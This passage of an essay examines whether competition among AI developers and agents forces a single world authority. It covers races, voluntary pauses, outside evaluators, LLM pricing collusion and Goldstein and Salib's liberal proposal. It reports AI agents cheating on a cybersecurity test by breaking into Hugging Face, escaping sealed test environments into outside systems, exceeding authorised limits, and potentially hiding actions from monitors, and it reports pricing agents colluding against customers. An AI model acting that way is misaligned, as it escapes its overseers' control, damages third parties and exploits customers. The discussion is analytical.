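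Premise 4 is therefore too strong. Rivals can usually find a settlement that both prefer to war, and trade, defence and inspection make such a settlement easier to keep. The premise becomes more plausible if AI changes the balance of power faster than rivals can check each other's promises. A singleton that kept control would end that problem, but its rise would be the largest possible shift in power. If A's chance of winning rises to 1 in the five-period example, peace can give B at most 110, so B has even more reason to attack before that happens.

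## Competition among today's AI developers and AI agents

Several companies are racing to build the most capable AI. If premise 1 is right, each will give up precautions it values to avoid falling behind, and if premise 4 is right, they will keep going even when they can see a disaster coming.

The lead among AI developers has changed quickly. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on an index that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests of AI models. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led alone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation.

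Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) claims that they have caught up. That looks exaggerated, because in September 2026 Xiaomi claimed a score of only 46 on the Artificial Analysis index for its best open-weight model, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Grogan is right that a company cannot take back a model once others have a copy, which limits what any agreement among the leading developers could achieve.

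The American government could overrule most of the leading AI companies, though so far it has mainly asked them for voluntary promises. The contest is therefore multipolar only among the companies themselves. However, the American government cannot overrule Chinese developers.

### A pledge withdrawn

Dasdan's working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives a clear version of the pessimistic case. It lists five conditions that together make a race to the bottom hard to escape: there are many independent parties; each can hold back or press on, and pressing on harms the others; each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do; all would be better off if all held back; and nobody can easily enforce this. Dasdan argues that AI meets these conditions more fully than nuclear weapons did, partly because civilian and military AI are hard to separate and limits are hard to verify.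 He observes that "voluntary pauses fail to materialize".

Two months later, in February 2026, Anthropic seemed to prove him right. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported that it dropped this pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what premise 1 predicts, because the company gave up a precaution for fear that its rivals would not take it. In the company's defence, a pause by a developer without a lead might do little to slow AI as a whole.

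### Pauses after accidents

Developers began to pause some of their training that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and, according to its post "Path to Astra", delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's Claude models reached the open internet from test environments that should have been sealed, and got into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

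In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, less than two weeks after pausing it.

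Companies do pause voluntarily, but these pauses are weak evidence against Dasdan's argument. Each followed an accident that had already given the company reasons to stop, since customers and investigators scrutinize a company whose software breaks into other people's systems. The pauses were also short, and rivals did not wait. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September incident. In such a close race, shelving a release was a larger sacrifice than a short pause, although a model that ignores its limits is also a poor product.

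### Inviting outsiders in

Some people in the industry wanted restraint that did not depend on accidents. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development to give safety research time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced their support.

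Amodei promised, without waiting for anyone else, to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, though he did not promise that Anthropic would slow down alone. In a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he calls this access the key step for verifying any commitment on pace and compares it to the way regulators place supervisors inside banks. Competitors copied this precaution instead of abandoning it. Altman pledged to do the same, and later that month six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

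Both companies have partly kept their promises. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had begun work inside the company and would publish its findings. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees have access. Anthropic cannot block publication, but it can ask METR to redact information in agreed categories. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements because they were voluntary, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

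In October, the nonprofit evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

The independence of outside evaluators is less certain. Gyges objects that METR shares a research centre with some staff of AI companies and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Anthropic also pays the consultancy Accenture to act as an evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Three OpenAI employees lost their jobs in October. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they lost them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its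 rules on sensitive information.

Even a fully independent evaluator may miss a danger. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn from a test how a model will behave in other settings. Developers also give up much less by admitting evaluators than by slowing down, so the matching pledges do not show that developers would match one another's delays.

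### When racing developers would hold back

Fudenberg and Koh work out when two profit-seeking developers would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each developer can advance at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, less than 1. If the more advanced developer gets ahead of safety research, both developers risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. At full speed, a developer's progress raises its own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β.

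Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10%, and *g* is 0.5. If both race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety research, their profits grow by 5% a year and they run no risk. If the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far ahead of safety research they are, then

pacing can last if the risk is at least (1 − *g*) × (α − β)

racing can last if the risk is at most (1 − *g*) × α

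In the example, these limits are 5% and 10% a year. Below 5%, the extra growth outweighs the danger for the developers, so they race. Above 10%, a leader would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing. Between 5% and 10%, the developers can settle into either both racing or both pacing. Both would earn more if both paced, but a leader that slows down while its rival races gives up 10 percentage points of growth to avoid a smaller risk. Each developer's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008 about the expectation of war.

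Faster safety research helps. If *g* rises to 0.8, the limits fall to 2% and 4%. But if the risk grows in proportion to the developers' lead over safety research, racing can remain stable even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI.

In this model, a developer that is behind has no reason to slow down, because the risk depends only on the more advanced developer. In the pacing outcome, the leader holds back and lets its rival catch up. Anthropic's revised policy partly fits this, since the company no longer promises to pause when it is behind. But in the model, equally advanced developers also hold back, while Anthropic wants a significant lead before it does so.

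When the risk is between the two limits, the threat that a rival will race too can deter each developer from speeding up. The threat is weaker if a developer can build a lead in secret. With a risk of 6% a year and future profits discounted at 15% a year, developers can keep pacing themselves only if a secret acceleration is discovered within about two years. If everything happened ten times as fast, it would have to be discovered within about eleven weeks. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators such as METR could shorten this delay, but they would have to reveal how fast a company is advancing, and Anthropic considers information about its computing power and training too commercially sensitive to publish.

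The model assumes only two developers, who agree about the risk. If one puts the risk at 3% and the other at 8%, the first will race and the second may feel it has to follow. A third developer with an open-weight model could also spoil an arrangement between the first two. Still, the model shows that a race that would ruin everyone can end even without an authority above the competitors.

### Many specialised systems

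Even a developer that won the race might not run everything with one system. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report produced by several agents, which are AI systems that act on their own. One agent divides up the work, a second searches for company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse them. None could produce the report alone. Businesses already choose cheaper models when they are good enough. Artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any task people routinely do, might therefore first appear as an economy of specialised agents.

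In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that varied groups of agents would also make more discoveries. Such groups try more approaches and are slower to settle on a wrong answer. Some members can make bold guesses while others check the evidence. Most doctors, for example, thought for decades that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept looking, and by 1984 two of them had good evidence that bacteria were responsible.

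These arguments count against a single mind but not against a single authority, because a world government could also run thousands of different agents, just as it could allow markets. An economy of specialised agents would not necessarily be good, either. It looks rather like the world of Bostrom's "mindless outsourcers", where there is nobody to benefit. Tomašev and colleagues raise the more immediate worry that individually harmless agents may do harm together without anyone being clearly responsible. They propose that agents trade in markets closed off from the open internet and real financial systems, and that people check important actions in these markets before they take effect.

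### Sellers that learn not to compete

Competing agents may also keep more slack than premise 1 predicts, at their customers' expense. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. In each of 300 rounds, each agent chose a price, then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. Their instructions were to earn as much as possible in the long run.

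Each product cost 1 to make. Two sellers who thought only about the current round would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93. The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set warned against actions that "undermine profitability", and the other mentioned that undercutting a rival usually leads to more sales. Prices settled above the competitive level with both sets, but they were much higher with the warning, and total profits then came close to a monopolist's.

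The agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. When the researchers reset a market to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with advice to avoid a price war, the agent charged more. Fish and colleagues report that their results also hold with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents choosing how much of each of several goods to produce divided the markets between them.

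The effect varies in strength. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the pricing experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profitability warning, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs but above the monopoly level in only about 5%. With the other instructions, the average price was below the competitive level. Garra then tested three remedies, with seven runs for each set of instructions. The table shows the results with the profitability warning.

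| Remedy | Average price | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| Telling agents that someone is monitoring the market | 1.58 | 1.47 |
| Deducting a penalty for high prices from profits | 1.51 | 1.47 |
| Adding a third seller | 1.33 | 1.38 |

The third seller worked best, even though it only picked random prices around the old competitive level. This is tentative because there were so few runs, and a seller that chose its prices strategically might have colluded with the other two. But the result suggests that collusion is harder to sustain when others can enter the market.

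Agents can keep prices high because each expects the other to retaliate, and developers might hold back for the same reason in Fudenberg and Koh's model. This restraint hurts customers when sellers avoid a price war, but it may benefit people in general when developers avoid a race. The two kinds of restraint can be hard to tell apart from outside, and some critics suspect that government action to slow AI would mainly protect the leading companies' profits.

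### Will competition teach agents to cooperate?

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that selection rewards cooperation only under certain conditions. Competition therefore may not favour agents that treat others well, even if people can stop using the rest. The same parties have to meet repeatedly and recognise each other, and they need ways to build reputations and punish cheats before much damage occurs. AI agents often deal with strangers or through intermediaries, and their owners can retrain them or hide behind shell companies.

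Trivedi and colleagues imagine three booking agents that reserve tables nobody intends to use, so that their own customers always have a choice. Restaurants respond by overbooking. On a Friday night, fully booked restaurants have empty tables while hundreds of people go without dinner. Everyone is worse off, even though each agent did its job. This is a good example of a race to the bottom, but it also shows that a small remedy may be enough, since a restaurant could charge a deposit.

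The pricing experiments, which they also cite as evidence that AI breaks these conditions, show nearly the opposite. The two sellers met 300 times and could see and punish every price cut, so the conditions for cooperation held, and the sellers colluded against their customers. Agents that deal with strangers are less likely to collude but more likely to cheat. Both kinds of agents need outside rules. Trivedi and colleagues do not conclude that a single system should take over, because nothing would be left to check it if its goals were slightly wrong.

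Premise 1 is therefore wrong about sellers that can retaliate against each other, but it is more plausible for AI developers, whose most burdensome restraint in 2026 came after accidents. Premise 4 is too strong, because developers that saw enough danger and could observe each other's progress would have reason to slow down on their own. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked governments to help build the tools for this, which suggests they did not expect competition to produce those tools.

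## The proposal to govern a world of AI by markets and democracy

AI developers may slow down if they see enough danger, and AI sellers may collude, but in either case the people affected need a way to set rules for them. Goldstein and Salib think people can adapt existing institutions to do this, even in a distant future with AI citizens and settled galaxies. Their defence of markets and democracy in *Liberalism Forever* challenges premise 5 more directly than a list of the dangers of a singleton does, because it offers an alternative.

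They compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx, who saw industry pushing down wages and concentrating wealth, and predicted a crisis. Wages are now far higher than in his time, and political power is more widely spread. They think Marx underestimated how liberal societies would respond, for example by building welfare states.

They take each standard argument for markets or democracy, identify the conditions it needs, and ask whether AI, space settlement or extreme growth would remove those conditions. They admit that some arguments weaken, including the argument that large electorates make good judgements. If each voter is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time. But if AI made a single official right 99% of the time, consulting another hundred people could improve accuracy by at most one percentage point.

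### Finding out what people want

Goldstein and Salib accept that AI will help planners process information, but they doubt that it can replace markets in drawing out what people know and want. Someone choosing between a cheap flat beside a railway and a more expensive one on a quiet street may not know what quiet is worth to her until she sees both prices. On a stronger view, which they take from Hayek, there is no fact about what quiet is worth to her for a planner to collect until she chooses.

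An AI that knew her well might predict this choice, which weakens their argument about familiar goods but not about new ones, such as the dish that no café has served.

The proposal also relies on a theorem that competitive markets, without failures such as monopoly or pollution, reach a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning that even a perfect planner could not make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. But a reader commenting on William MacAskill's essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026) pointed out that an outcome can be Pareto efficient with one person doing wonderfully and eight billion in misery. According to a second theorem, the right transfers of wealth, followed by trade, can reach any efficient outcome, including a fair one. A government has to make those transfers, so much of the case for markets depends on the case for democracy.

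### Cheaper bargains

Suppose a data centre saves $100,000 a year by using noisy fans, which cost the hotel next door $150,000 in lost business. The hotel could pay the data centre $120,000 to replace them, and both would gain. But if lawyers and noise experts charged $60,000, there would be no deal, since the two firms would gain only $50,000 between them before those fees.

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach an efficient result in all such cases, whoever had the legal right to begin with. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to reduce such transaction costs by checking quality, detecting fraud and monitoring contracts. If the deal cost $5,000 to arrange, the firms could solve the problem without a regulator.

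The argument is weaker if the noise disturbs 1,000 households that lose $150 each. Every household would like the others to pay for quiet fans. Cheaper lawyers do not remove this temptation to free-ride, and the usual remedy is for a government to tax everyone.

### Why elected leaders provide public goods

A public good, such as clean air, benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it. To explain why democracies provide such goods, Goldstein and Salib use "selectorate theory", which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in 2003. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

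Suppose a leader can spend $1 million in a country of 1,000 people. A water system would cost the full $1 million and be worth $3,000 to each person. If she needs the support of ten generals to stay in power, she can give each of them $100,000 instead, which they will prefer. If she needs the support of 501 voters, she can give each of them only $1,996, so they will prefer the water system. Building it becomes the better way to stay in power once she needs more than 333 supporters.

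The theory predicts how leaders behave when they need many supporters, but it doesn't explain why they would keep needing them. In a podcast conversation about the paper, Goldstein and Salib discuss how AI could make autocracy more competitive, because a ruler with loyal AI officials and soldiers may need no human coalition. In the example, such a ruler could keep the whole $1 million.

### Correcting mistakes

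Elections also let people remove a bad government without bloodshed. Voters don't need to know which policy would have been best, only that things are going badly. Goldstein and Salib think this argument is stronger for the far future. Nobody can know in advance which policies will suit a world so unlike ours, and a dictator who lived for thousands of years could keep a bad policy for just as long.

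This is probably their best argument against an unaccountable singleton, and Mao's refusal to change course during the famine supports it. But elections can correct only mistakes that voters notice in time. No later government could recall a probe travelling at near light speed, and contented citizens like those Hanson imagines would have little reason to vote anyone out.

### A 20% chance of something better

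Some philosophers want to aim higher than ordinary liberal government. MacAskill calls a state of society a "viatopia" if it is on track for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. In his formal definition, which Goldstein and Salib quote, a viatopia's expected value is at least half the value of the best feasible outcome.

They object with an example. A small group with good morals could seize power, end democracy and steer society indefinitely. This plan has a 20% chance of success, and success would produce a society worth 50% of the maximum. The alternative is to keep markets and democracy, which are certain to produce one worth 45%. The expected values are

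illiberal plan: 0.2 × 50% = 10%

liberal plan: 1 × 45% = 45%

Only the illiberal plan offers any chance of a viatopia, but on average it is much worse than the liberal plan. Its chance of success would have to be 90% for the two to match, or higher if failure led to a lasting tyranny worse than nothing.

The result depends on the invented figure of 45%. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill expects that if humanity survives this century, the future will be less than 10% as good as it could be. If liberal institutions achieved only 10%, the two plans would tie, and at 5% the seizure of power would be better. Goldstein and Salib answer that even 10% would be acceptable if no other institutions could do better. That is true, but the argument then depends on how likely a well-meaning coup is to succeed and stay well-meaning. A 20% chance seems generous, given how many revolutionaries have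 promised to use absolute power well and then failed to.

The example is a fair objection to choosing policies by a threshold, but a weaker one to the rest of MacAskill's proposal. His essay also calls for keeping a wide range of futures possible and for letting better arguments win over time, and a group that ruled indefinitely could easily prevent both.

One version of viatopia is the "long reflection", a period in which a safe and stable society works out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. Goldstein and Salib object that economic growth would change the world in the meantime. At 3% a year, the economy would be about 370 times larger after two centuries, so a society that wanted to finish thinking first would have to stop growing. They ask whether the long reflection would require bans on AI development and space settlement. If not, they see little difference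 between it and the debate that liberal societies already have.

A defender of the long reflection could reply that only a few irreversible steps, such as sending probes to other galaxies, need to wait. This would give up much less growth, but every power able to launch a probe would have to comply, since a rival that left early could claim most of those galaxies while the others were still deliberating. Even this narrow version therefore seems to need worldwide enforcement.

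### Bostrom's three doubts about free markets

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom considered whether a free market without a singleton could protect beings who enjoy life. People who value such beings could spend their own money on them and invest the rest in more productive but joyless enterprises. He gave three reasons to doubt this would work.

One risk is that joyless competitors might take other people's property, either in a coup or, more subtly, by persuading governments to pass unfair laws. Each side could rob the other, but Bostrom expects the more productive side to gain overall. Goldstein and Salib rely on courts, elections and the separation of powers to protect property. These institutions work today, but Goldstein and Salib do not show why they would hold against a much more productive group that wanted to take them over.

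Bostrom also thinks that values may drift. Suppose that in each generation 1% of the beings who enjoy life turn into joyless workers, and 0.1% of the joyless workers turn back. Eventually only about 9% of the population would enjoy life. Goldstein and Salib say that the case for liberalism does not depend much on people having good values, because markets serve whatever people want. This does not answer Bostrom, since a market would serve a joyless population equally well. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that getting stuck with bad values would be more worrying if welfare consists of things like pleasure or friendship rather than getting what one wants.

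The remaining doubt is about free-riding. Suppose a million people would each value the survival of joyful beings at $100, and a fund to secure it would cost $10 per person. If everyone paid, each would gain $90. But one person's $10 pays for only a millionth of the fund, and that share is worth a hundredth of a cent to her, so she keeps her money and hopes the others will pay.

In *Moral public goods are a big deal*, published by the research group Forethought, Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor examine the same problem on a larger scale. They imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill her galaxy with happy civilisations, which everyone values a little, or with simulations of herself, which she values a thousand times as much. If everyone chose civilisations, she would get a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much to her, so she would be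 a thousand times better off than if everyone chose simulations. But she would do better still if she chose simulations while the others chose civilisations.

Forethought had hoped that superintelligent AI could prevent free-riding by arranging voluntary contracts, but found the problem surprisingly hard to escape. Someone could even avoid contributing to happy civilisations by altering her own mind so that she no longer valued them. Forethought therefore recommends spreading power widely under a government that can tax people for the shared goods they vote for. It warns against a world of millions of independent states in which nobody can compel contributions.

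Selectorate theory gives a reasonable answer to this doubt within one country, because an elected leader gains votes by taxing people for something most of them want. That answer doesn't work between countries, because each would prefer the others to pay for the survival of joyful beings, and no electorate covers them all.

### Governments that no longer need their people

All these replies assume that governments will keep answering to voters. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that they may not. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines several recent scenarios, including theirs, in which people lose control step by step without a sudden AI takeover.

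In their account, markets and states serve people largely because they depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and people can spend mainly because they are paid for their work, which accounts for about 60% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI did all this work, people would lose most of their bargaining power, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

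For a long time, the change might look like progress. Crime could fall and public services improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Companies that replaced their workers could use the profits to lobby for weaker rules, which would help them replace more. Firms and countries that kept people in charge would fall behind those that did not, consistent with premise 1. Eventually AI-run businesses might outbid people for land and energy, leaving people unable to afford necessities in a booming economy.

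As in their paper on AI rights, Goldstein and Salib argue that people may keep well-paid work even if AI is better at every task. They accept that this could stop being true if AI needs the same scarce resources that keep people alive. Their main reply is that if most people lose their jobs, most voters will demand redistribution because they do not want to starve. Once people have that money to spend, businesses will still have reason to make what they want.

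Kulveit and colleagues had considered redistribution. They think it moves the problem from the economy to the state, because people would depend on the government for their income just as the government stopped depending on them for taxes. They point to "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and so can take less notice of their citizens.

Goldstein and Salib answer that this misapplies the idea of the rentier state. The economist Hazem Beblawi described such states as living on income from abroad that takes only a few people to collect. A Gulf government that owns its country's oil fits this description, but a government that taxed privately owned AI would not, because it would depend on owners who could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production. Redistribution would also let more people buy a share of the AI. If one company owned all of it, the majority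 could vote to take its profits.

They are right about Beblawi, but their reply assumes that voters and owners keep their power. An employer loses workers' skills when they strike, but if owners shut down a data centre, a government with AI police could seize it and turn the machines back on. A vote to take a company's profits has no effect unless officials enforce it, and by then the officials might be AI systems that the same company supplies.

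Supporters of the proposal cite Norway as a country that has stayed responsive to its citizens despite its oil, but the example only partly supports their case. Norway was a democracy long before it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it still needs its citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Pensioners are a better example. Most no longer work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But younger voters also have reason to care about pensioners, because they have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. An AI-run state would have no such reason to care about people who cannot work.

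Goldstein and Salib also cite a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson about why rich elites gave poor people the vote. In this theory, a promise to share wealth was not enough to prevent a revolution, because the elite could break it once the danger had passed. The vote was harder to take back, so it made the promise believable. If AI police made revolution hopeless, rulers would have much less reason to keep such promises.

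Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology may also give citizens cheap and powerful weapons, and that AI soldiers with goals of their own may demand a share of the wealth. Neither is very reassuring, because weapons that frighten a government also endanger everyone else, and AI soldiers might not bargain for people.

Kulveit and colleagues do not show that democracy would collapse. Officials often obey election results because the law requires it and they expect other officials to obey, and such habits can outlast the conditions that created them. But citizens' bargaining position would be getting worse, as Germany's was in 1914. The liberal proposal has the best chance if citizens use the time when governments still need them to secure control over AI police and tax systems.

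### When votes can be copied

Goldstein and Salib concede that AI could break democracy in another way. If each AI system has a vote, whoever can afford the most computing power can produce the most voters. Suppose a country has 100 million human voters, and running a copy of an AI system for the hour it needs to vote costs $1. One person could outvote everybody else for a little over $100 million. Leaders would not need to provide public goods for ordinary people, and a promise backed by the vote would be worth little.

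They suggest several remedies:

- **Excluding agents that serve someone else.** An AI built to do what its owner wants would get no vote, because it would only duplicate the owner's.
- **Capping the AI vote.** AI systems with preferences of their own could vote, but together they would have only a fixed share of the total.
- **Limiting copying.** The law could restrict how many new AI systems anyone creates.
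- **Controlling what copies believe.** The law could require random variation in new systems' political views, or require developers to give them basic liberal values.

Excluding agents that serve someone else is sensible, but officials would have to tell an AI's own preferences from ones its maker had given it. A cap is easier to enforce and still leaves AI systems with a lot of influence. If they had 20% of the vote and voted together, they would need only 37.5% of human voters to reach half the total. Whoever made the most copies could also control most of that 20%, unless another rule prevented it.

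Random variation addresses this problem more directly, because nobody would pay for millions of votes without knowing how the voters would use them. Giving AI systems liberal values is harder to reconcile with liberalism, since a government that designs its voters' values also influences its own re-election. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, capping their votes may also be unjust. Goldstein and Salib say that the right choice depends partly on whether these systems have wellbeing, which nobody yet knows.

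They would put many of these rules in a constitution, so that an ordinary majority could not repeal them. They compare the rules to the American Bill of Rights, and to the Senate, where states have equal representation whatever their population.

### How far this is from a mild singleton

A country can cap AI votes without waiting for its neighbours, because AI systems that cannot vote can still work. Bostrom's argument that a protective country falls behind therefore does not apply to the cap, though it does apply to a limit on copying, since a neighbour that allowed unlimited copying could have a much larger workforce.

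Countries would also need shared rules for any common institutions. If seats in a world parliament depended on population, a member could win a majority by copying its citizens. Giving each member the same number of seats would prevent this, but a member might then split into many small states to gain seats.

Goldstein and Salib imagine a future with many levels of federation. Planets govern themselves in different ways, while those across large regions of space agree on a few constitutional ground rules for peaceful relations. The broader the federation, the less it requires of its members. Goldstein and Salib do not explain who would act against a planet that broke the ground rules, for example by sending out probes that burned whatever they reached.

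If the federation could always stop such a planet and prevent any rival from replacing the federation itself, it would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom notes that even a singleton can let its inhabitants experiment, as long as it can step in when an experiment threatens its constitution. A weaker federation would not be a singleton, but its members would have to enforce the rules together and would face the same difficulties that independent states have in keeping agreements.

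Goldstein and Salib's real disagreement with Bostrom is over permanence. They oppose any "dominant institution" whose military and economic power nobody can contest, and they value democracy because it keeps policies open to change. Bostrom's singleton has to rule out some changes forever. But Goldstein and Salib also want to protect certain rules from ordinary majorities, and rules against buying elections with copied voters would be of little use if a temporary majority could suspend them.

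Their case against premise 5 is strong if the singleton would be a central planner or a ruler nobody could vote out. It is much weaker if the singleton would be a democratic federation that enforces a few common rules, because their own proposal needs something close to that.
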